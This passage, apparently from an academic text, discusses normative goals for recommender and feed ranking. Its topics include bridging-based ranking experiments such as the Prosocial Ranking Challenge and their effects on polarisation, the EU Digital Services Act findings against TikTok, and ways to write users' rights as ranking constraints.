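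These replies justify making a choice, but they don't show that every operator has the right to make it. The appeal to editorial responsibility is weaker for a platform that most of a country uses, because leaving it means losing access to the public debate. Lazar objects to a private company deciding alone what deserves attention. Even if an AI system ruled public communication perfectly, serving everyone's interests and sharing the benefits fairly, he says people would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule. He argues that users' consent isn't enough, because a platform's choices also affect people who never joined.

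Public-service media have a better claim, because a democratic state has given them a duty to inform the public. Staff at the BBC have said they need metrics for the values in their editorial guidelines, and staff at the German broadcaster ZDF have said public values are harder to evaluate than ordinary recommendation quality. A public duty also narrows the choice of target. A broadcaster that must be impartial could defend equal or proportional shares of the rent debate, but would struggle to justify giving 80% to the less common view.

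Lazar would extend this arrangement to platforms. Democratic governments would stay out of daily ranking decisions but would set a broad mandate and hold platforms to it, which he thinks is roughly the intent of the Digital Services Act. The state could fund independent platforms modelled on the BBC, or change the incentives of private ones so that they no longer profit from engagement and surveillance. He wants this distance from government because states are the greatest threat to free communication, and a public that depends on the state for attention can't easily hold it to account. Until such mandates exist, he would let companies act on the basis of their competence, provided they sincerely pursue communicative justice and help to bring the mandates about.

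Even a legitimate operator needs a source for the target. The pool of articles reflects the newsroom's habits, so a newspaper that rarely quotes tenants can match its pool exactly and still ignore them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest outside standards, such as the parties' shares of political power. Voters have at least approved those shares, but a movement without a seat in parliament would get no space in the recommendations. The choice of four models is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that researchers rely too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and neglect agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent part of democratic politics.

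Lazar also asks platforms to publish their rules in advance, apply them consistently and let outsiders audit the results. If a newspaper did this with its target, readers could check the feed against it. Publishing the target would also help people who want to exploit the metric, a risk that Vrijenhoek and colleagues raise. For example, if an alternative voice is defined as anyone without a Wikipedia page, a landlords' association can get its press releases promoted by quoting people who don't have one.

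## A social goal tested in the field: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The democratic models set targets for what a feed contains. Some researchers instead choose an effect they want feeds to have on society and test which rankings produce it. One such goal is to reduce affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the opposing party. This does not require agreement about policy, since two people can disagree completely about a rent cap and still get on.

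In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five algorithms with this kind of goal on Facebook, Reddit and X. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, built three of the entries and added two of their own. They recruited 9,386 American participants and altered the feeds of everyone outside a control group for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

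### Bridging-based ranking

Most of the algorithms draw on bridging-based ranking. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They think a healthy society needs conflict of a less destructive kind, and they don't want everyone to agree. They also warn that simply showing people more posts from the other side can make hostility worse.

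A ranking system can't observe trust, so it needs a proxy. One candidate is "diverse approval", meaning that people from groups that usually disagree like the same post. Suppose Republicans would give post A a 5 and Democrats would give it a 1, while both would give post B a 3. The totals are equal, but if the system scores each post by the lower of its two ratings, B ranks higher, with a 3 to A's 1. This is the maximin formula applied to groups, but the designers use it because they take approval from both sides as a sign that the author wrote with both in mind, not because they want to help the less satisfied party.

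Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos would also do well on this measure without improving political debate.

### The five algorithms

Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first posts in their feeds, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server. The server changed the list and sent it back. For the control group, it returned the list unchanged after the same delay.

- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit. The scores estimate whether a text shows reasoning, a personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity.
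- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average but subtracted points for hostile or manipulative writing.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that clash with common ideas about each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. GPT-4o rated the posts, and filters removed outrage-bait and strongly partisan material.
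- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that GPT-4o-mini expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to rate at least 3 out of 5.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them from left-leaning sources, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It matched them to topics in the user's feed and limited them to 15% of the user's daily posts.

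The second algorithm's formula is

score = B − ½ · M − ½ · T

where B is the average of the six positive scores, M covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and T is the average of four scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

In an invented example, a tenant's detailed, furious account of being evicted scores 0.6 for B, 0.6 for M and 0.2 for T. Another user's polite question about how a rent cap would work scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first algorithm ranks the tenant's post higher, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the second ranks the question higher, by 0.3 to 0.2.

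### What changed

The team surveyed participants when they joined, again in the week before the election, and again in the week before the inauguration in January 2025. The polarisation index combined how much warmer people felt towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party than from the other.

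Averaged over all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The gap in warmth, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades in the United States, so the change reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. The fall in the index is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 1.5-point change on its own isn't.

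Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four survey questions. These asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Stray and colleagues summarise the result as more reports of negative experiences, although the index also includes the two questions about positive experiences. They found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

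The study's preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes. With that many tests, one can easily come out positive by chance. If the algorithms did nothing, the polarisation result would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is above the 0.5% threshold that a simple correction for ten outcomes would set. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold. The evidence that the algorithms made the platforms less pleasant is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

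The results for news knowledge also differed by party, which the average doesn't show. Scores on a short quiz about recent headlines fell by 0.15 standard deviations among Republicans and didn't change significantly among Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be a fluke, but a platform would want to check it before adopting any of these algorithms.

Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These are changes of roughly 7 to 11%, because average use in the study was only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day, respectively. Total time on the three platforms, the preregistered measure, fell by 0.19 minutes, which wasn't significant.

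The pooled figures for time probably describe only two of the algorithms. The supplement gives the same figures, to within 0.001 minutes, for the two Perspective algorithms alone. The statistical model compares people who joined on the same date and are equally far into treatment on the same day. The control group has the same start date as the Perspective algorithms, about a month before the other three, so the model has almost no control group for those three. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives an increase on X of 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32. The survey results don't have this problem.

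The table shows the separate estimates. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
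| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimated effects on polarisation are negative, but the study was too small to show that any algorithm worked better than another. Diverse Approval, the most direct version of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect. Its designers hadn't systematically checked the language model's predictions of what each party would like, so the small effect may be due to poor predictions rather than to bridging itself. Add News was meant to inform people, but it reduced polarisation without improving their knowledge of the news.

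The decline in user experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it had no proper cycle of user testing, and that news about the other side may just be "kind of a downer".

The sample limits how widely these results apply. The team contacted over 250,000 people, of whom about 17,000 installed the extension. Just over half of them kept it for a week, and 3,739 people answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who remained may be unusually patient. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on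 their phones, which probably weakened the effects.

### Two other experiments

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter experiment on X, which involved 1,256 people over ten days in the summer of 2024. It builds on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ranking objectives. An earlier version of the 2025 paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the scoring. A language model checked each political post for eight things: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship,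 social distrust, social distance from opponents, and biased judgement of politicised facts. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. While scrolling, those who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time on the site.

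Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with these 2.1 points, but their figure is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents. About half of the change in the longer study seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own side, in which case their warmth towards opponents rose by less than a point. The shorter study also has wide margins of error, with a range of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that ranking affects partisan hostility, which experiments with chronological feeds had not shown, but the effect of a realistic change in ranking is probably small.

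A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University pursued a different goal, to give users an accurate picture of what other people think. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

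Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also led people to think their network was more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, gave users a more accurate sense of what their network thought about toxic posts, and was more enjoyable after the election. These results are mostly about how users perceived others, so they don't show that users became less hostile themselves. Bluesky's users also lean left.

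In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out how much each user is heard. The university describes a less neutral algorithm, which also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Reducing the influence of frequent posters isn't neutral either, because the organisers of a protest movement may post far more than anyone else.

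### A goal that no single user need want

Sorting feeds by what each user values could produce the Challenge's algorithms only by luck. Those algorithms are meant to change how groups of people regard each other, and much of the benefit of one person's calmer feed goes to people who never see that feed.

Suppose 1,000 people use a platform, and a calmer feed reduces each person's enjoyment by 1 unit but also makes them a little less hostile, which is worth 0.01 units to each of the other 999. Someone who switches alone loses 1 unit and gains nothing, but if everyone switches, each person loses 1 unit and gains 9.99. A ranking system that maximised users' total satisfaction with their own feeds would not make this change, even though it would leave everyone better off. The students who wanted TikTok switched off for their whole campus faced a similar problem. Ovadya and Thorburn describe divisive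 behaviour as having an externality, the economists' term for a harm that falls on third parties.

A utilitarian could therefore support a slightly less pleasant feed, but would need to know how much others benefit. The Challenge measured part of the loss to users but couldn't measure most of the benefit to others, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a country. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform made the change, since less polarised people share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale. Someone could also value a less hostile public for its own sake, much as Lazar, in his account of communicative justice, values a public that can act together. They wouldn't need evidence of improved well-being, but would have to explain why users should accept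 a worse feed for it.

The polarisation index is an odd measure of either kind of good. It falls as much when people feel colder towards their own side as when they feel warmer towards their opponents. If everyone felt 10 degrees of warmth towards both parties, the gap would be zero, while 90 degrees for one's own party and 50 for the other leaves a gap of 40. An algorithm that directly minimised this gap could level down, like the penalty on unequal utility in friend recommendation. None of the five algorithms minimised it directly, because they scored posts without using participants' answers to the questions about polarisation.

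The Challenge also raises a question of consent. Participants agreed to small changes to their feeds, but the researchers didn't tell them which algorithm they had. In the ten-day experiment, 74% noticed no effect on their experience. A platform that did this to all its users would be trying to change their political feelings without their noticing. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that every system for directing attention influences people, often with worse aims. This is true, but it's a better reason to tell users than to say nothing. Members of the Challenge team are now building feeds that Bluesky users can choose. Voluntary feeds avoid the consent problem, but in the example of the 1,000 users, nobody would choose the calmer feed for purely selfish reasons, and in practice the most hostile users may be the least likely to try one.

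### Whether less polarisation is better

Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy and say they want to make it constructive. They cite research that connects affective polarisation with intolerance, political violence and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for some of these connections. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a designer can't assume that reducing animosity will also reduce support for violence.

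Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, object to making lower polarisation the goal. They argue that equality and justice must not be sacrificed for social cohesion. Groups fighting for equality often cause polarisation, they say, because they threaten people who benefit from the existing order. The civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked a strong backlash. Researchers who treat polarisation as the problem can end up blaming both sides for a conflict over one side's subordination. They add that in the less polarised period many scholars look back on, both parties generally upheld white rule in the American South.

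The scoring rules are open to this objection. An activist in 1960 might have written that she despised the politicians defending segregation, would never compromise with them, didn't trust their voters and wouldn't have one as a friend. Her post could count as partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust and social distance. Those are four of the eight categories, enough for the ten-day experiment to push her post down the feed, although she supported neither violence nor anything undemocratic. Perspective's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who "seem to violate the author's ethical values", whether or not they have done anything wrong.

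A platform could respond by demoting only posts that support violence or undemocratic practices, a rule Kreiss and McGregor would presumably accept. But in an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three other categories predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of facts. If they are right, the narrower rule would be easier to justify but might do little to reduce polarisation.

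Kreiss and McGregor show that a fall in polarisation isn't always an improvement. They agree that polarisation is harmful when groups stop accepting each other's right to take part in politics, and they don't show that movements for equality need feeds that favour contempt. The reason hostility falls also matters. A Democrat may feel warmer towards Republicans because she learns that their views are less extreme than she thought, or because she no longer hears about a law that harms her. Only the first change corrects a mistake, but the index counts both equally.

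Bridging can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that, in a simulated feed, a bridging algorithm reduced moral and emotional political posts but led people to underestimate how common some of these posts were. People who see little of others' anger may be calmer because they don't know how many of their fellow citizens have a grievance.

Some people on the left and on the right also dislike the same disadvantaged minority, as Ovadya and Thorburn note. A post attacking that minority could get high ratings from both parties, and a formula that takes the lower of two party scores doesn't account for the minority's own view. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest constraints on which kinds of bridging a system may promote.

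## Rights as limits on ranking: the European Union's case against TikTok

A constraint works much like a right when it protects a minority from a ranking that most people like. The European Union brought rights into the regulation of feeds with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law whose strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

Article 34 of the DSA requires these companies to look for "systemic risks" in their services at least once a year, and again before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. One of the four categories of risk is negative effects on fundamental rights. *Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage on rights, which lists dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection. The other three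 categories cover illegal content; harm to public debate, elections and security; and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting recommender systems.

Neither article forbids a particular ranking. A company breaks the law if it fails to look properly for risks or does too little about them. It can comply even if some of its users come to harm. It can also be in breach without proof that its feed harmed anyone, because Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones.

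### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The February findings concern addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission says that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts their brains on "autopilot", which may lead to compulsive use. It says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said the parental controls require time and skill from parents. Its proposed remedies include phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender.

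EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed these findings because they could push platforms to rethink basic design choices. A second set of findings in July dealt with the protection of minors.

The third set, of 6 November, is about ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok didn't adequately assess or reduce this risk. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises two objections to TikTok's safeguards: measures to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, and pressing "not interested" may not change much, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than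 to users' explicit choices.

For example, suppose a feed scores each video by the share of it that a user will probably watch, and subtracts 0.2 if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. The system predicts that she will watch 90% of a diet video and 50% of a cooking video. Even though she has pressed "not interested" on other diet videos, this one scores 0.7 and ranks above the cooking video, which scores 0.5.

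The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It called the February findings "categorically false", as Daher (2026) reported in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports TikTok's response to the November findings, which was that they misrepresent how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

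In a roundup posted on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described the breach as preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A DSA case can also end in a settlement. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, the Commission will close one case against Meta once the company makes reporting illegal content easier, though a separate inquiry into addictive design on Instagram and Facebook continues.

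### Three ways to write the right as a condition

The November findings combine different ideas of what it would mean for a feed to respect its users' rights. Switching off viewing time is **a ban on an input**. If t and t′ are any two records of how long a user watched each video, and h is everything else the system knows about her, the condition is

score(p | h, t) = score(p | h, t′) for every video p

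An auditor could test this by feeding the system the same history with different viewing times and checking that the order of videos stays the same. Nobody has to measure sadness or decide which videos are dangerous. In the example above, the diet video would score −0.2 and the cooking video 0, so the cooking video would rank first.

The ban is easy to get around, though. If the system still records whether a user finished a video, or how many videos she swiped past in a minute, it has much of the same information. Engineers could also train the system on other people's records to predict how long someone like her will watch. It would then pass the auditor's test because it doesn't read her own viewing time. To be effective, the ban would have to cover what the model learns to predict as well as what it reads. Even then, a user who often likes diet videos could get a feed full of them.

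**A ceiling on an outcome** deals with that case directly. Let n(u) be the number of videos the system shows user u in a week, and nₛ(u) the number that belong to a sensitive category. The condition is

nₛ(u) / n(u) ≤ c for every user u

If c is 10% and a user sees 400 videos a week, at most 40 can be about dieting. The system may use any signal to choose them.

To check a ceiling, somebody has to label the videos, which is difficult because a woman describing her recovery from anorexia and a woman promoting a starvation diet may use the same words. The ceiling also has to apply to each user separately. If 1% of users get feeds in which 60% of the videos are about dieting, and nobody else gets any, the average across all users is only 0.6%.

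A regulator could instead limit the harm itself, for example by capping how much a feed may raise the risk of an eating disorder compared with a reference feed. Harm is closer to the law's concern but much harder to measure. A regulator can't measure the feed's effect from TikTok's ordinary records, because people who are already unhappy may seek out sad videos. A randomised experiment could measure it, but only as an average for a group of users, and the organisers would have to leave some vulnerable people on a feed that they suspect is harmful.

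The third way is to treat the right as **a goal to be promoted**. The designer adds a term to the objective:

maximise (1 − μ) · engagement + μ · Σᵤ r(u)

r(u) is the degree to which user u enjoys the right, and μ is the weight of rights relative to engagement. This version needs the most measurement of the three, since r(u) must be comparable between people and someone has to choose μ. It also permits trade-offs between people. Suppose a redesign would bring 100 teenagers below the ceiling on diet videos and push 10 others above it. If r(u) is 1 for everyone below the ceiling and 0 for everyone else, the redesign raises the sum of r(u) by 90. If the ceiling is instead a strict limit for every user, both the old feed and the new one violate it, and the engineers would have to look for another.

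### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about rights might want to minimise the total number of violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". They would have to punish an innocent man if this calmed a mob that would otherwise violate many more people's rights. Nozick held that rights are side constraints on action, which forbid each agent from doing certain things to others even when doing them would prevent more violations elsewhere.

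Suppose a teenager will leave TikTok for a rival app unless TikTok shows her 50 diet videos a week, and the rival would show her 100. If the goal is for her to see as few as possible, TikTok should show her the 50. If TikTok has a side constraint against showing anyone more than 40, it must not show her the 50, and the rival is responsible for what it shows her. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the teenager ends up worse off. Nozick would reply that treating a person as someone with rights means not using her in this kind of calculation. This reply is weaker here than in the case of the mob, because the person made worse off by respecting the constraint is the same person it is supposed to protect.

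A constraint in a program therefore isn't always a side constraint in Nozick's sense. A ban on an input fits his idea best, because it limits what the company does, whatever the results. Such a ban would even stop TikTok from treating long viewing of diet videos as a warning sign and recommending fewer of them. A ceiling on the videos TikTok shows also limits its conduct. But a ceiling on how many people develop eating disorders limits an outcome, and a company might meet it by harming a few people to protect others.

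Only the structure of Nozick's distinction is useful here. The rights he recognized were libertarian, mainly rights against force, theft and fraud, and he would probably have said that people who freely open an app should tolerate its recommendations.

In European constitutional thinking, by contrast, rights are often weighed against other principles. The legal theorist Robert Alexy describes constitutional rights as "optimisation requirements", which the state should fulfil as far as the facts and competing legal principles allow. Zanghellini (2019), in *Why rights are not optimisation requirements*, objects that this obscures what moral rights are and how they work in practical reasoning, but accepts that there are some reasons to treat constitutional rights this way, within limits. The DSA is closer to Alexy's view, because a duty to take "proportionate" measures requires the company to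 weigh the protection a measure gives against its drawbacks. A law full of references to rights may therefore still produce something that looks like a weighted sum.

### Thresholds and probabilities

Article 34 also requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an expected harm that can be added up across people, as welfare can. Suppose a feed gives each of 100 million users a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mental health problem. About 10,000 people would be harmed, and each could say that the platform violated their rights, even though an engineer may consider the risk to any one user very small.

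A strict side constraint is hard to apply to this case. If any chance of harm violates a right, no feed is permissible, even a chronological one. If only chances above some level count, somebody has to choose that level, which seems hard to do without weighing the harm against the feed's benefits. Nozick could not see a principled way for natural-rights theories to set this level. The Commission's objection that TikTok's measures don't "sufficiently" reduce repetition raises the same problem, because an engineer needs a number to program that standard.

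A right keeps some of its force as a limit even when a regulator expresses it as a number. Once the regulator has set a ceiling of 10% for each user, TikTok can't justify exceeding it for one teenager by pointing out that a million other people enjoy their feeds more. The regulator weighs these interests once, when it sets the ceiling, rather than leaving the ranking system to do so at every refresh, and the weighing is public if the regulator explains its choice. If the score instead included a large penalty for exceeding 10%, a big enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it. The right loses some of its authority if the regulator raises the ceiling whenever compliance becomes expensive, so the difficulty of changing the ceiling matters as much as its level.

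### Users, speakers and platforms

A limit that protects viewers also reduces the audience for the people whose videos it restricts. People who post about grief or recovering from an eating disorder have a right to free expression, and other users have a right to hear them. If a designer writes both sides' claims as constraints, no feed may satisfy them all. Suppose 1,000 users each see 100 videos a week, and at most 10% of those can be on sensitive subjects, or 10,000 places in total. If 500 people post on those subjects and the platform guarantees each of them 30 views a week, it needs 15,000 places. It then has to relax one of the constraints, and a list of rights doesn't determine which.

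People also disagree about what the risk is, as *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes for disinformation. Some people consider foreign influence campaigns a serious danger, but add that such campaigns succeed largely through the public's reaction and that politicians who keep warning about them may therefore make things worse. There is as little agreement about what platforms should do, and this has already led to public conflict over how the Commission enforces the DSA. Platforms must often decide whether to demote suspected disinformation before anyone knows if doing so would protect voters from deception or silence a legitimate opinion.

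Platforms claim rights of their own, including the freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects in Europe, and freedom of speech in the United States. *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Texas law, for example, forbade them to discriminate by viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws applied to. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state can't interfere with this merely because it would prefer a better balance of views.

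The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any standards about content. A feed that favours bridging posts, or follows a model of democracy, expresses a judgement about what people should see, so it has a good claim to constitutional protection, and a stronger one than a feed that gives people whatever they will watch. An American state might therefore be able to restrict engagement-based feeds but not to require any of the alternatives.

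The form of the restriction would also matter, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out a subject, as a cap on videos about body image would. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos would apply to every subject and probably be easier to defend, but it would give less control over which videos people see.

The moral weight of a company's claim is also debatable. An editor's freedom matters partly because readers can turn to other papers, and because the editor takes responsibility for what the paper prints. TikTok's managers, by contrast, have never seen most of the videos their system recommends. Still, a government that can dictate the order of posts could use that power against its critics, which is a reason to protect platforms' choices even if companies have no moral rights.

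### Well-being inside a law about rights

When the Commission opened the case, it referred to "the fundamental right to the person's physical and mental well-being" (quoted in BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors*, 2024). The Charter protects everyone's "physical and mental integrity" and gives children a right to the protection and care that their well-being requires, but it has no general right worded that way. The DSA lists serious harm to well-being separately from the risks to fundamental rights.

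Integrity differs from well-being. A doctor who operates without consent violates a patient's integrity even if the operation does her good. Well-being varies by degree and for many reasons, and a person can become worse off without having been wronged. A law that protects well-being as a right therefore needs a theory of welfare, and the Commission's findings draw on several. Their references to sadness and anxiety fit a hedonist theory. The concern about autopilot and lost self-control resembles the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, and the advice to rely on explicit preferences comes from a stated-preference view.

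These theories can conflict in the cases that worry the Commission most. Someone with an eating disorder may search for videos of extremely thin people and tell the app that she wants more. A feed that follows explicit preferences will show her more. A designer who wants to withhold the videos has to say either that they are bad for her whatever she wants, or that she would not want them if she were well. Greater reliance on explicit preferences would also do little for the many people who never use the controls.

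The theories also lead to different interpretations of the same evidence. The Commission treats frequent opening of the app as a possible sign of compulsion. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so frequent opening suggests that the user expects to benefit. Each interpretation is plausible for some people, and a count of visits can't show which one applies to a given user.

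One part of the November case depends less on a theory of welfare. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that users "cannot easily escape" the rabbit holes, which is a complaint about control. A regulator could turn it into a testable condition, such as requiring that pressing "not interested" cut the number of similar videos by at least 80% over the following week. An auditor could check this with test accounts, although someone would still have to define "similar". The condition would help only users who want to escape, but it would give them power over their feeds without requiring the regulator to decide what is good for them, so it resembles an ordinary right more closely than a duty to protect well-being does.

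### A right to constructive optimisation

Under the DSA, the company chooses the objective and then manages the risks. In *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) think companies should not choose the objective alone, because the largest platforms' recommenders perform a public function when they determine who sees news, job openings and government announcements. In their view, the DSA does not yet reflect this principle, and they call its approach "proprietary".

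Their standard comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who based justice on two values, self-development and self-determination. Self-development means being able to learn and use satisfying skills in settings that others recognise, and to express one's experience where others can listen. A recommender that spreads medical misinformation during a pandemic damages self-development, because people need their health to pursue anything else. Self-determination means taking part in deciding what one does and under what conditions, so a recommender damages it when users can't influence the system's goals.

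No ranking formula can meet the demands of self-determination. Naudts and colleagues follow the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that people lack freedom whenever someone can interfere arbitrarily with their choices, even if that person never does. Even if TikTok adopted every change the Commission proposes and its users were delighted, they would still be under its power as long as it could reverse the changes without consulting anyone. Naudts and colleagues therefore want everyone affected by the rankings, including people who don't use the platform, to have a real say in the optimisation goals, meaningful alternatives, a part in design and evaluation, and enough information to contest decisions. They also call for special attention to marginalised groups.

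Micklitz and colleagues, who include the same four researchers, had already drafted legal wording in 2024. The first paragraph would require companies to organise the design, operation and evaluation of their recommenders in a way that "takes into account the legitimate interests of users" and social groups in realising their fundamental rights. Companies would have to prove they had complied and publish the choices they made. The draft's explanation calls this "less of an enforceable right and more of a legitimate expectation" that would guide the interpretation of existing law. Under Article 34, for example, a company that couldn't show how it had listened to affected groups would face a presumption of systemic risk.

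The proposal also covers more than the DSA, which defines a recommender as an automated system that suggests or prioritises information. *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), a longer study behind the draft, recommends that regulators examine management's targets, performance reviews and hiring as well as the software. This would help with the weakness of input bans. If TikTok removed viewing time from the score but kept paying bonuses for longer sessions, its engineers would still have an incentive to find a substitute.

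The wording is much weaker than the philosophy, because a company can take an interest into account and then give it a weight of 0.01. The duty to document the decision would at least expose that weight to criticism, and a presumption of risk gives companies a reason to consult people. But consultation favours groups with the time and money to take part. Naudts and colleagues recognise this and ask regulators to fund underrepresented groups.

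Participation can also conflict with the draft's aim of serving people's "true considered interests". If a representative assembly of users voted to keep viewing time as a signal because it makes the feed more entertaining, a regulator who overruled them would be claiming to know their interests better than they do, but one who accepted the vote would leave the few people whom the feed makes ill unprotected from the majority's decision. Rights as Nozick understood them are meant to protect individuals in that situation, so giving users a say in the objective can't replace limits on what the objective may do to a single person.

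## The right to choose a feed: Dutch and Australian rules

A law can also let users opt out of a platform's objective without changing the objective itself, as Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA do. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to choose one and change it at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. A chronological feed qualifies, and a list of the most popular posts in the country presumably would too.

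### The Dutch case against Meta

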